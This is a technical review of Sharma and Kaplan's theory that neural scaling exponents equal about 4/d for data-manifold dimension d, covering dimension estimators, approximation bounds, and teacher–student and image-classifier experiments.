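# Sharma and Kaplan's data-manifold account of neural scaling laws

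## The scaling laws to be explained, and how a dataset's dimension is measured

A neural network's error falls roughly as a power law as the network grows. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) proposed that this happens because the network approximates a smooth function on the data manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the raw data. If the manifold has d dimensions, the exponent of the power law should be about 4/d.

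Training a network adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, to reduce a score called the loss. For a network that predicts a quantity, the loss is usually the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the prediction and the true value. For a network that assigns probabilities to possible answers, it is usually the cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave the correct answer. Unless stated otherwise, loss here means loss on data the network did not see in training.

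A power law relates the loss L to the number of parameters N by L ∝ 1/N^α, where α is the scaling exponent. Taking logarithms gives log L = constant − α log N, so a plot with logarithmic axes shows a straight line of slope −α. Doubling N always multiplies the loss by 2^(−α). Halving the loss takes four times as many parameters if α = 0.5, but about 9,000 times as many if α = 0.076.

### The scaling laws for language

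The figure of 0.076 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a January 2020 OpenAI study by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues. They trained Transformers, the type of network behind the GPT models, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The training set, WebText2, held 20.3 million documents that Reddit users had linked to, or about 23 billion tokens. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. They left the embedding parameters, the tables that turn tokens and their positions into vectors, out of this count because including them obscured the trend.

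Loss fell as 1/N^0.076 across this range, or about 5% for each doubling of N. To isolate the effect of data, the team trained one large model on subsets of WebText2 of different sizes and ended each run when the test loss stopped falling. In these runs, loss fell as 1/D^0.095, where D is the number of tokens. The network's layout hardly affected the loss. For example, a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, fell with nearly the same exponent even though the models had trained only on WebText2.

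The fitted formula has no floor, so the loss it predicts approaches zero as the network grows. The loss on real text can't do this, because nobody can predict the next word with certainty. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten eventually, though they saw no sign of it. Subtracting an estimate of the floor leaves the reducible loss, which falls more steeply, so the exponent depends somewhat on how the curve is fitted.

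Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they lacked a solid theoretical understanding of the laws and hoped that someone would find the "statistical mechanics" beneath their "thermodynamics". They did suggest, based on power laws in older statistical methods, that an exponent might be, very roughly, the inverse of the number of relevant features in the data.

Sharma and Kaplan asked why the curve is a power law and what fixes its exponent, which is 0.076 for language but was about 0.5 in earlier work on image classification. They also asked why the line stays straight over so many orders of magnitude and where it ends. Their last question was why LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time, scale much as Transformers do. They describe the losses of the two architectures as differing only by a constant factor, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The OpenAI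 study found that LSTMs matched Transformers on tokens early in a passage but fell behind on later ones, so the gap also depends on how much text comes before the token.

Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, led the OpenAI study with Sam McCandlish and listed both affiliations on it. The theory paper followed three months later under the Johns Hopkins affiliation alone, with thanks to McCandlish and to Tom Henighan, another co-author of the OpenAI study. Sharma and Kaplan submitted it to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in October 2020, and it appeared in February 2022 under a new title, *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension*. For language, they used the OpenAI study's exponent of 0.076 instead of fitting one themselves. That exponent was published before the theory, so nobody could have tuned it to fit. But Kaplan knew it when he and Sharma wrote the paper,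 so language was not a blind test of the theory.

### The data manifold

A grey-scale picture of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 4,096 numbers, or one point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (Levina and Bickel, 2004) discusses a set of such pictures, all of one artificial face. Only the lighting and the horizontal and vertical orientation vary, so three numbers determine each picture, and the points lie on a curved, roughly three-dimensional surface inside the larger space. Such a surface is called a manifold. Its intrinsic dimension, d, is the number of independent coordinates needed to locate a point on it.

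Counting these coordinates takes some care when the data lie on a curved surface, such as that of a sphere. Latitude and longitude locate any point on the sphere's surface, so d = 2. Principal component analysis, the standard tool for reducing dimensions, identifies perpendicular straight directions along which the data vary. On an evenly covered sphere it finds three, all equally important, because the surface curves through all three dimensions of the space around it. But a small patch of the sphere is nearly flat, so a method that uses only close neighbours can recover d = 2.

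In Sharma and Kaplan's usage, the manifold depends on the task as well as the data. A network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs can ignore the colour of a sofa in the background, and a network that predicts the next token needs only the features of a passage that bear on that token. The same photographs can therefore give manifolds of different dimension for different tasks. Sharma and Kaplan allow that the manifold may also depend on the network's architecture.

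Sharma and Kaplan measure a dataset's dimension, d, in a trained network rather than in the raw pixels or text. They feed inputs to the network and record the activations of its last hidden layer, the list of numbers that the layer passes to the output. Each input gives one point, and d is the dimension of the resulting cloud of points. Because d can be measured only after training, the theory connects two measurements on trained networks and cannot forecast a scaling exponent from raw data. They concede that on real data the theory would be tautological without an independent measurement of d.

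Sharma and Kaplan chose the last hidden layer because earlier work on image classifiers had found the lowest dimension there. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Almost every layer in common use is a Lipschitz map, meaning that it stretches distances by at most some fixed factor, and such a map cannot raise the dimension of the data passing through it. The true dimension can therefore only fall or stay level from one layer to the next, so it is lowest at the end. But estimates from real networks usually rise through the early layers before they fall, so the estimators must be responding to something besides the true dimension. This is less of a problem for Sharma and Kaplan because they mostly compare networks at a single layer, but it is still a reason not to treat an estimate as a literal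 count of coordinates.

Measuring a dataset's dimension is also difficult in principle. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) points out that a finite set of points has no intrinsic dimension, because a one-dimensional curve can always be drawn through all of them. Only the distribution that produced the points has a dimension, and any estimate of it relies on assumptions about how sharply the surface the data lie on may bend.

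### Estimating a dimension from two neighbours

Sharma and Kaplan mostly used TwoNN, an estimator that Facco, d'Errico and colleagues introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2017). It needs only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and second-nearest neighbour, r₂.

Suppose the points are evenly spread, at least as far out as the second neighbour, and draw a ball of radius r₂ around the chosen point. Exactly one other point lies inside, the nearest neighbour, and it is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. Volume in d dimensions grows as the d-th power of the radius. The chance that the nearest neighbour lies within r₂/μ of the centre is therefore (1/μ)^d, which is also the chance that the ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds μ. The ratio then has the cumulative distribution

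F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d).

The density of the points cancels out, leaving d as the only unknown parameter. The formula can be rearranged as −log(1 − F) = d log μ, so plotting −log(1 − F) against log μ gives a straight line through the origin with slope d. To estimate d, one computes the ratio for every point, sorts the ratios, uses each one's rank to estimate F, and fits the line. Facco and colleagues discard the largest tenth of the ratios because outliers distort the slope. On one heavy-tailed dataset of dimension 20, the estimate was 6 with the outliers and 22 without them.

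Setting F to one half gives the median ratio, 2^(1/d). The table gives this ratio for three values of d, the last of which is close to the TwoNN estimate for the final layer of the language model GPT-2. The other columns come from applying the same volume rule to an evenly filled ball.

| Dimension d | Median ratio of second to first neighbour distance | Median distance from the ball's centre to the nearest of 10,000 points, as a share of the radius | Factor by which the number of points must grow to halve neighbour distances |
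|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | about 1% | 4 |
| 17 | 1.04 | 57% | about 130,000 |
| 140 | 1.005 | 93% | about 10^42 |

The ratio distinguishes low dimensions well, dropping from 1.41 to 1.26 between d = 2 and d = 3, but between d = 100 and d = 140 it drops only from 1.007 to 1.005. In that range, a disturbance that shifts the ratios by two parts in a thousand changes the estimate by forty dimensions. Such disturbances are hard to avoid, because in 140 dimensions the nearest neighbours are almost as far away as all the other points, so the assumption of even density has to hold across nearly the whole dataset. More data barely helps, as the last column shows.

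The older maximum-likelihood estimator of Levina and Bickel makes the same assumption but uses k neighbours. At each point, it averages log(T_k/T_j) over the nearer neighbours j, where T_j is the distance to the j-th neighbour, and takes the inverse. The final estimate is the average over points. Schulte and Rügamer note that TwoNN amounts to the case k = 2. A larger k gives less variable estimates but includes more distant neighbours, so curvature and uneven density cause larger errors. Levina and Bickel found that their estimates were too high when k was very small and too low when the dimension was high, a fault they thought all dimension estimators shared. Sharma and Kaplan used this method to check TwoNN, but because both methods make the same assumption, agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

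A better check is to use data of known dimension. Sharma and Kaplan generated points that filled cubes and tori (products of circles) of dimension 2 to 128. TwoNN was fairly accurate up to about d = 20. Above that, its estimates were usually too low, but on the torus they were often too high, and they were still reasonably accurate near d = 100. Sharma and Kaplan attribute the low estimates on cubes to the sharp edges, where points have fewer neighbours. Facco and colleagues, whose tests stopped at dimension 20, had attributed estimates that were too high to the same edges. The direction of the error evidently depends on details of the test, and nobody knows the corresponding details for a network's activations. Schulte and Rügamer do find that the underestimation grows drastically as the true dimension rises.

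Later tests suggest that TwoNN can be unreliable even below dimension 20. In a trial from *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025), with 2,000 unevenly spread points on manifolds of dimension 5, 10 and 20, it returned 4.9, 5.9 and 5.7, so its estimates did not distinguish 10 from 20. Noise raises the estimate instead. In a calibration from *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026), with 500 slightly noisy points on spheres of dimension 1 to 8, TwoNN overestimated the dimension by factors of roughly 2 to 18, giving 18.7 for a one-dimensional circle. When neighbours are closer together than the size of the noise, the distances between them mostly reflect the noise. To guard against this, Facco and colleagues had proposed repeating the estimate on smaller random subsamples, whose points lie farther apart, and looking for a range in which the estimate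 stays steady.

Sharma and Kaplan varied both the number of points and the number of neighbours, and in most cases their estimates changed little once they had enough points. They still warned that systematic errors could be larger than the visible scatter, especially when the measured dimension is high. This makes the theory harder to test when the exponent is small, because α ≈ 4/d gives an implied dimension of 4/α. An exponent of 0.5 implies a dimension of 8, which TwoNN might be able to check. The language exponent of 0.076 implies about 53, well outside the range where the synthetic tests went well, and Sharma and Kaplan's summary plot shows the dimension measured for GPT only as a lower bound.

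## Theory: why the exponent should be about 4/d

Sharma and Kaplan start from a textbook problem with no neural network in it. The task is to approximate a function f on a d-dimensional cube whose sides have length 1. Cut the cube into cells, smaller cubes of side s. Each side of the large cube holds 1/s of them, so their total number is

N = s^(−d).

A model can store one number per cell, the value of f at the cell's centre, and predict that value throughout the cell. If the slope of f is bounded, the error is at most proportional to the distance from the centre, so it is of order s and the squared error is of order s². Since s = N^(−1/d), the mean squared error falls as N^(−2/d).

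A constant ignores the slope of f. If each cell instead gets a linear function that matches both the value and the slope at the centre, only the curvature of f causes error. For a smooth function with bounded second derivatives, this error grows as the square of the distance, so it is of order s² and the squared error is of order s⁴:

L ∝ s⁴ = N^(−4/d).

A linear function in d dimensions has d + 1 parameters, while a constant function has one. This difference multiplies the total parameter count by a fixed factor, so it doesn't change the exponent.

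On the interval from 0 to 1, linear pieces of width 0.1 approximate f(x) = x² to within 0.0025, and halving the width cuts this maximum error to a quarter. Constant pieces of the same width are off by up to 0.0975, and halving the width only roughly halves that. *Neural Scaling Laws by Data Manifold Dimensions* (Liu, 2023) gives the general rule that, if f is smooth enough, polynomial pieces of degree k produce a loss that scales as N^(−p(k+1)/d) when the loss is the p-th power of the error.

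### From cells to networks

The theory applies most directly to networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The rest of the network only multiplies by weights and adds, so the output is a linear function of the input as long as no unit switches on or off. The slope changes where a unit switches, so the network computes a piecewise linear function.

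Sharma and Kaplan treat a ReLU network with N parameters as if it had about N adjustable pieces, laid out on the data manifold instead of in the space of raw inputs. The d in the exponent is therefore the dimension of the manifold. Some parameters must map the data onto the manifold, but in Liu's description their number is fixed, so they don't affect the exponent.

A deep network with N parameters can have far more than N linear pieces, but Sharma and Kaplan count only N because the network cannot set all the pieces independently. *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling* (2023) puts the same count in terms of data: N parameters can fit about N points, and N points on a d-dimensional grid lie about N^(−1/d) apart. This estimate is plausible but not a theorem, and some very deep networks can beat it. Sharma and Kaplan's theory of networks, which they call conjectural, also assumes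 unlimited training data, a target that varies smoothly along the manifold, and training that finds a good arrangement of the pieces.

Cross-entropy needs one more step. It equals the entropy of the true distribution, which is the floor, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true ones. For each possible answer i, let t_i be the true probability and t_i + δ_i the network's. Expanding in powers of δ gives

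KL = −Σ δ_i + ½ Σ δ_i²/t_i + …

Both sets of probabilities add up to one, so the δ_i add up to zero and the first term vanishes. The network converts scores called logits into probabilities. If the logits are piecewise linear, then each δ_i is of order s² and the KL divergence is of order s⁴. The exponent is again 4/d, but only for the loss above the floor and once the errors are small.

This matters for language, because the OpenAI exponent of 0.076 comes from a formula without a floor. In *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) calculate how a floor changes the apparent slope. They take a loss of c + (1 − c)/N^(1/3), where c is the floor and 1/3 is roughly the exponent in the later "Chinchilla" scaling law for language models. Once N passes ((1 − c)/c)³, which is about a million for c = 0.01, the floor exceeds the other term and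 the apparent exponent falls towards zero. A curve with a true exponent of 1/3, and so an implied dimension of 12, could therefore be mistaken for one with an exponent of 0.076 and an implied dimension of 53. Succi and colleagues are concerned with the cost of further scaling, which depends on the apparent slope, but a test of Sharma and Kaplan's theory should use the reducible loss.

### Predictions

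Halving the side of every cell takes 2^d times as many parameters and cuts the loss 16-fold. For d = 8, that means 256 times the parameters, and the exponent is 0.5. For d = 53, it means about 9 × 10^15 times the parameters, and the exponent is about 0.075. Halving the reducible loss when d = 53 takes 2^(53/4), or roughly 10,000, times the parameters.

The theory uses these numbers to explain the long straight lines. It is reasonable to expect the loss to change smoothly while the resolution changes by a modest factor, and in high dimensions such a change corresponds to an enormous range of network sizes. The OpenAI models spanned a factor of about two million in N, which for d = 53 would shrink the sides of the cells by only 24%.

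With 1.5 billion parameters and d = 53, s is about 0.67, so there are too few cells to divide every side of the cube even once. But the derivation assumes cells so small that f is nearly linear inside each one. With cells this large, that can hold only if f varies gently across the whole manifold, which the theory doesn't guarantee.

The theory also predicts where the line ends. Suppose the reducible loss is c/N^(4/d) and stops mattering once it falls to some small value ε. Solving for N gives

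log N_max = (d/4) log(c/ε),

so the logarithm of the largest network on the line should grow in proportion to d, as long as c does not depend much on d. The line can end sooner if the training data run out and the network starts to fit their accidents. Sharma and Kaplan also mention a manifold shaped like a pancake, with a thin extra dimension that only very large networks can resolve.

Since d depends mainly on the data and the task, different architectures should have similar exponents. This is how Sharma and Kaplan explain why LSTMs and Transformers scale alike. An architecture that mapped the same data to a lower-dimensional manifold would have a larger exponent, so its advantage would grow with network size. Within one architecture, networks of every size along the straight line should have the same d.

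Changing the loss function while keeping the data fixed tests the factor of 4. If training minimises |error|^p, an error of order s² contributes a loss of order s^(2p), so α ≈ 2p/d, which gives 4/d for squared error (p = 2).

The theory also predicts an exponent larger than 4/d when the manifold is a product of several factors and the target is a sum of functions, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, each of which depends on the position in one factor. A network can compute each function in a separate block and add the results in its last layer. The error on the function whose factor has the largest dimension, d_max, falls most slowly and comes to dominate the loss, so Sharma and Kaplan predict α = 4/d_max. If one function has three variables and another has six, the measured dimension should be about 9, but the exponent should be 4/6, or 0.67, instead of 4/9, or 0.44.

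### A bound, and what it costs

The cell argument shows that an approximation of a certain quality exists, but a better one may exist. In the extreme case, a linear target needs only one piece in any number of dimensions. Sharma and Kaplan therefore state their result as α ≳ 4/d and expect equality only for generic functions, which have no special structure.

Michaud, Liu and Tegmark (2022), in *Precision Machine Learning*, extend the idea from sums to formulas in general. The product x₁x₂x₃ has three inputs, but a network can compute it in two steps, each multiplying two numbers. A diagram of such steps is called a computation graph, and the largest number of inputs to any step is its maximum arity, d*, which is 2 here. If a network learns these steps, its squared error should fall as N^(−4/d*), however many inputs the whole formula has.

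To test this, Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU networks on formulas from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*. They compared these networks with simplex interpolation, which joins the training points with flat pieces and cannot use a formula's structure. The interpolation error fell as expected from the cell argument, with d equal to the number of inputs. On formulas with many inputs, the networks often did better than interpolation, and at least early in the curves they usually scaled as if the dimension were d*. Networks with the formula's structure built in scaled similarly and performed slightly better, which supports the explanation.

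The inputs in these experiments filled their space evenly, so the raw data had no low-dimensional manifold. The structure of the target alone raised the exponent. Real data could have both low-dimensional inputs and a simple target structure, and we can't distinguish the two from the scaling exponent.

The inequality also makes the theory harder to refute. If the measured d is larger than 4/α, as it is for GPT-2, the target may have special structure. Sharma and Kaplan also suggest that there may be no single layer that holds the whole manifold, or that Transformers may superimpose several manifolds, which would raise the measured dimension. A measured d below 4/α should count against the theory, but TwoNN tends to underestimate high dimensions, and the bound describes the best possible weights, which training may not find. The easiest prediction to refute is that α equals 4/d for generic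 functions, and testing it requires a target known to be generic.

### What Bahri and colleagues proved

In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, including Sharma and Kaplan, extended the theory to dataset size and proved a weaker version of it.

They distinguish two regimes. In the variance-limited regime, a network of fixed size trains on increasing amounts of data, D. Its loss approaches a limit, and the gap falls as 1/D, whatever the data. Rohin Shah, in *Theoretical models that predict scaling laws*, gives an informal reason. A finite training set shifts the learned weights away from the values they would reach with unlimited data, by a random amount whose variance is proportional to 1/D. The first-order effects on the loss cancel on average, leaving second-order effects proportional to the variance. Similarly, when a network grows wider on a fixed dataset,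 the gap falls as 1/width.

In the resolution-limited regime, which is closer to practice, either data or parameters are effectively unlimited, and the other is too scarce to capture the target in detail. The exponents are typically below 1 and depend on the data. Suppose a network is large enough to fit all D training examples exactly. On a d-dimensional manifold, a new input lies about D^(−1/d) from the nearest example. If the target and the network's output both change at a limited rate, the error at the new input is at most of order D^(−1/d). Bahri and colleagues prove that the loss then obeys the same bound, provided that the loss also changes at a limited rate as the error grows. They also prove a bound of order N^(−1/d) for a function that matches the target at N random points, and they assume that a network with N parameters can match it there.

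The theorems guarantee an exponent of only 1/d, a quarter of the predicted one. For d = 53, that is 0.019 instead of 0.075. To explain the larger exponent, Bahri and colleagues expand the loss at a new input in powers of the distance to the nearest training example. If the leading power is n, the loss falls as D^(−n/d). They argue that n is at least 2 in general, and at least 4 if the network is an accurate piecewise linear approximation. They offer this as an estimate for typical cases and do not prove it.

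Shah first argued that n = 2 for any sufficiently well-behaved loss, but withdrew the argument after a reader pointed out that a network can match the target at a point and still have the wrong slope there. The error then grows in proportion to the distance from that point, so a squared-error loss has n = 2 but an absolute-error loss has n = 1.

Bahri and colleagues also derive the exponent from the data's statistics in one case. Under certain conditions, a very wide network behaves like a linear model, a weighted sum of fixed features in which training changes only the weights. A kernel function measures how similar two inputs are in terms of these features, and its eigenvalues measure the strength of independent patterns in the data, from strongest to weakest. If the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i^(1+a), a model that captures the first N patterns misses a remainder proportional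 to N^(−a), so the loss has exponent a.

Classical theorems show that the eigenvalues of a kernel with t continuous derivatives on a d-dimensional manifold must fall at least as fast as 1/i^(1+t/d). If they fall no faster, which Bahri and colleagues expect of generic kernels, the scaling exponent is t/d. The same eigenvalues determine scaling with N and with D, so the two exponents should be equal. For language they are fairly close, at 0.076 and 0.095, which imply dimensions of 53 and 42. But most networks learn their features during training, and Bahri and colleagues found that trained features scale noticeably better than random ones. The linear model therefore illustrates the theory more than it explains ordinary networks.

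### How smoothness and depth change the exponent

The 4 in 4/d is 2β, where β is the assumed smoothness of the target. A function with bounded second derivatives has β = 2, and one with only a bounded slope has β = 1. A function with β below 1 is jagged and can change by about s^β over a short distance s. In each case, an approximation with cells of side s can achieve an error of order s^β, so the squared error falls as N^(−2β/d). Proofs that arrive at 2/d are consistent with Sharma and Kaplan because they assume only β = 1, in which case linear pieces have no guaranteed advantage over constants.

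Real targets may be rougher still. Succi and colleagues draw an analogy with turbulence, where the difference in velocity between two points grows as the cube root of the distance between them. They conclude that a target with roughness exponent h (1/3 in this example) lowers the scaling exponent to about 4h/d. Roughness does lower the exponent, but for h below 1 the cell argument gives 2h/d, because a straight piece fits a jagged function no better than a constant does. They also conclude that any dataset with d above 40 must have an exponent below 0.1, which wrongly treats 4/d as an upper limit on the exponent rather than a lower one.

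The possibility that language models have rough targets weakens the link between exponent and dimension, although Succi and colleagues do not measure how rough those targets are. Under the cell argument, a scaling exponent determines only the ratio of β to d. An exponent of 0.076 fits both a target with β = 2 on a manifold of 53 dimensions and a target with β = 1/3 on a manifold of about 9.

For very smooth targets, the exponent can exceed 4/d. As *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains, linear pieces on a regular grid gain nothing from smoothness beyond β = 2, but deep ReLU networks can exploit it by approximating polynomials. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk (2019), in *The phase diagram of approximation rates for deep neural networks*, show that a network whose depth grows only as the logarithm of N can achieve a squared error that scales as N^(−2β/d) for any β.

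Much deeper networks can double that exponent. Yarotsky (2018), in *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks*, proved this for β = 1, and Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk extended the proof to every β. Their construction divides the cube into coarse patches and each coarse patch into many fine ones. A single weight encodes the coefficients for all the fine patches in a coarse patch, and a long chain of layers decodes them one by one. N parameters can therefore control more than about N pieces, contrary to Sharma and Kaplan's assumption. The table compares the squared-error exponents each method can guarantee for all targets of a given smoothness.

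| Smoothness β | Linear pieces on a regular grid | ReLU networks with depth growing as log N | Very deep ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.67/d | 0.67/d | 1.33/d |
| 1 | 2/d | 2/d | 4/d |
| 2 | 4/d | 4/d | 8/d |
| 4 | 4/d | 8/d | 16/d |

No ReLU network can guarantee a faster rate than the last column gives, and there are good reasons to doubt that trained networks reach that rate. Any improvement on 2β/d requires depth to grow as a power of N, and the fastest rate requires it to grow almost in proportion to N. The faster guarantees therefore don't apply to networks that only get wider, like the image classifiers that Sharma and Kaplan trained. The weights must also be extremely precise, and a slight change in the target can require them to jump. The theorems establish only that suitable weights exist, and gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps, seems unlikely to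 find them.

Michaud and colleagues found that ReLU networks trained to fit a function of one variable did worse than linear interpolation with the same number of parameters. A ReLU network can represent any piecewise linear function of one variable exactly, so they attribute the whole shortfall to imperfect training. On such simple problems, a measured exponent below 4/d may therefore reflect the training method rather than the data.

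## Controlled experiments: synthetic functions and image classifiers

Sharma and Kaplan ran teacher–student experiments, in which a student network learns to imitate a fixed teacher network, to test whether α equals 4/d on generic targets whose dimension they could control. The teachers were untrained networks with random weights, 20 inputs and two hidden layers of 600 units each. Sharma and Kaplan set the dimension of the problem by holding some inputs at zero, leaving between 2 and 19 active.

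The students were far smaller, with roughly 1,000 to 10,000 parameters. They trained on an unlimited supply of fresh inputs, drawn uniformly from a cube with one dimension per active input. The teacher's output was either a single number, with squared error as the loss, or a pair of probabilities, with cross-entropy as the loss. Students learned from the exact probabilities rather than from labels sampled from them, so the targets contained no noise.

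### Random teachers

For each number of active inputs, Sharma and Kaplan trained students of many widths, plotted loss against N on logarithmic axes and took α from the slope. The points stopped following a straight line for the larger students, apparently because training no longer found good weights. To decide where to end each fit, they fitted a circle to the first few points, then to progressively more, and kept the set whose circle had the largest radius, meaning the straightest set. This rule kept them from choosing a convenient endpoint by eye, but it also favours straight lines, so the fits are better evidence about the slope than about whether the curve is a power law.

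Sharma and Kaplan estimated d from 12,000 activation vectors from each student's last hidden layer, using TwoNN, an estimator based on each point's two nearest neighbours. The estimate rose by only about 10% from the smallest student to the largest, so d was nearly constant along each line, as the theory requires.

Across all teachers, the best fits were d = 4.08/α for cross-entropy and d = 3.9/α + 0.71 for squared error. Both are close to the predicted d = 4/α. The raw number of active inputs also rose linearly with 1/α, but with slopes of 5.6 and 5.28.

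With 10 inputs and cross-entropy, the implied dimension 4/α was 8.06 and the measured d was 8.85. With 19 inputs, they were 13.28 and 13.74, close to each other but far below 19. The agreement was worst with two inputs, where 4/α was 3.89 and d was 1.89, because the exponent α was about 1, half the predicted value. With squared error, two inputs gave a 4/α of 2.06, so the mismatch does not occur in all two-input problems.

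There are two likely reasons why d and 4/α both fall short of the number of inputs. TwoNN may underestimate d, as it did on other evenly filled cubes. Random teachers may also be nearly linear in some directions, which would make them easier to imitate than generic functions. To test the second explanation, Sharma and Kaplan varied one of a teacher's inputs at a time, holding the others at random values, and measured how well a straight line fitted the output. They repeated this 200 times for each of 5,000 random teachers and kept the least linear one.

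Vetting reduced the slope for the number of inputs from 5.6 to 4.61 and left the slope for d at 3.79, still close to 4. But the improvement was modest at 9 inputs, the most Sharma and Kaplan tried with vetting. There, 4/α on the fitted lines rose from about 7.6 to 8.1, while d rose from 7.7 to 7.9. Near-linear teachers therefore explain only part of the shortfall.

If the rest comes from TwoNN, the close match at 19 inputs is partly luck, because an estimate that was too low happened to agree with an exponent that was too high. Sharma and Kaplan suggest, but did not test, a less accidental connection in which the thinly populated regions that lower the estimate also contribute little to the loss, so a network doesn't need to model them precisely.

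Bahri and colleagues dealt with the problem another way, by leaving out the estimator. They used teachers with 2 to 9 inputs and took the number of inputs as d. They varied the size of the training set, D, instead of the size of the student, and averaged over eight random seeds. The exponents were close to 4/d. They also repeated the original experiment on network size, again comparing the exponent with the number of inputs, and report a close match.

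These experiments are good evidence that dimension affects the exponent, because the experimenters changed the number of inputs and kept nearly everything else the same. They can't show that photographs or text lie on a low-dimensional manifold, since the low dimension was built in. The target functions were also computed by neural networks, which probably makes them easier for another network to fit than arbitrary functions with the same number of inputs.

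### Sums of teachers, other losses and the end of the line

In a more demanding test, Sharma and Kaplan separated the exponent from the measured dimension by adding together the outputs of vetted teachers that each had their own inputs. The largest number of inputs to any one teacher should then determine the exponent, while TwoNN should still measure the dimension of all the inputs combined. They used a different teacher for each set of three inputs so that a student could not save parameters by learning one function and reusing it.

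| Inputs of the teachers in the sum | 4/α for the largest part alone | 4/α for the sum | Measured d for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 3 | 3.3 | 2.46 | 5.52 |
| 3 + 3 + 3 | 3.3 | 2.66 | 7.29 |
| 3 + 6 | 4.9 | 5.76 | 7.86 |

The implied dimension agrees only roughly with that of the largest part, differing by up to 25%. But in the first two rows the implied dimension is less than half the measured d, and adding a third three-input teacher hardly changed it. The theory predicted this gap from the measured d in advance, which makes it the most impressive of the synthetic results.

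The test with other loss functions is less informative than it looks. Sharma and Kaplan used a teacher with d ≈ 7, trained students to minimise |error|^p for values of p from 1 to 5, and found that α followed the predicted 2p/d. However, if a larger network reduces the error by the same factor everywhere, the exponent for |error|^p will be p times the exponent for |error|, whatever causes the error to fall. Only the factor 2/d is specific to this theory, and the squared-error experiments had already measured it.

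Sharma and Kaplan tested whether log N_max grows in proportion to d, where N_max is the size of the largest network on the straight line. The synthetic data had no noise to flatten the curve and end the line, so they chose an arbitrary loss of 0.006 as the endpoint and found how large a student had to be to reach it. The natural logarithm of this size rose as 0.45d + 0.69 for cross-entropy and 0.84d + 0.54 for squared error. For teachers with few inputs, every student they trained had a loss below 0.006, so they extrapolated the fitted line to smaller networks.

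This result mostly follows from the exponents already measured. It adds only that c, the constant in the loss c/N^(4/d), does not vary much with d. Sharma and Kaplan also recorded where the straight lines ended. For cross-entropy, the endpoint rose roughly 8-fold, from about 800 parameters at d = 2 to about 6,000 at d = 14, while the threshold rose about 220-fold. These lines ended because training failed, so their endpoints don't test the prediction either.

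### Image classifiers

For real data, Sharma and Kaplan trained small convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier, on four public datasets: CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten categories), MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street). They varied each network's size by changing its width and stopped training when the test loss reached its minimum. The table also gives the dimension implied by the training loss at that point.

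| Dataset | 4/α from test loss | 4/α from training loss | Measured d |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 17.83 | 14.19 | 17.04 |
| MNIST | 5.95 | 6.59 | 9.38 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10.67 | 12.03 | 9.92 |
| SVHN | 10.71 | 9.76 | 11.43 |

On three of the datasets, d and the test-loss value of 4/α are within about 7% of each other. On MNIST, the exponent is well above 4/d, which is consistent with the theory if the target has special structure. Four datasets with only two or three distinct dimensions are weak evidence for a linear relationship, but the ordering is roughly right.

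The closest match is on CIFAR-10, but it is weaker than it looks. The formula for the network's size gives a range of only about 5,400 to 70,000 parameters. If the fitted line held over that whole range, the loss would fall by a factor of 1.8, and many curves look straight over so short a stretch. Even the smallest networks also overfitted, doing better on their training images than on new ones, whereas the theory assumes unlimited data and therefore no such gap. Sharma and Kaplan acknowledge that the overfitting makes the error in α hard to judge, and that the trends on the other three datasets are less clear.

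The measured dimension is just as uncertain. For one CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was 17.1 with two neighbours, 15.5 with 16 and 12.6 with 128. In a comparable check on a teacher–student network, it fell only from 9.2 to 8.2. If the true dimension for CIFAR-10 were 12.6, the measured exponent would be below 4/d, contrary to the theory. 4/α could be anywhere from 14 to 18 and d from 13 to 17, so the two are compatible, but agreement to within 5% is a coincidence.

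More powerful classifiers give a different exponent and dimension for the same photographs. Sharma and Kaplan cite earlier studies that found an exponent of about 0.5 for the error rate on CIFAR-10 and a dimension of about 8, compared with 0.22 for the loss and 17 in their own networks. These numbers also fit the theory, since 4/0.5 = 8, but they come from different networks, so the comparison isn't clean. They do count against the idea that the dataset alone determines the exponent. The theory can accommodate a doubled exponent only if the better architecture also represents the data on a manifold with half as many dimensions.

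Bahri and colleagues also ran experiments on real images, varying the number of training examples. They used a small convolutional network and a much larger classifier, a Wide ResNet, and compared 4/α with the measured dimension for the small network's datasets and others. They describe the relationship as "less clear" than for the teacher networks. The exponent also depended on the network's width. For Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, it increased with width up to a point and then levelled off, while depth had a milder effect.

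Two other experiments by Bahri and colleagues bear on what the manifold is. They merged the 100 photograph categories of CIFAR-100 into broader groups, which changed the loss but not, visibly, its scaling exponent. They also added random noise to the CIFAR-10 images, and the exponent changed strongly with the amount of noise. They conclude that the networks may mostly be learning the structure of the images, whatever the classification task.

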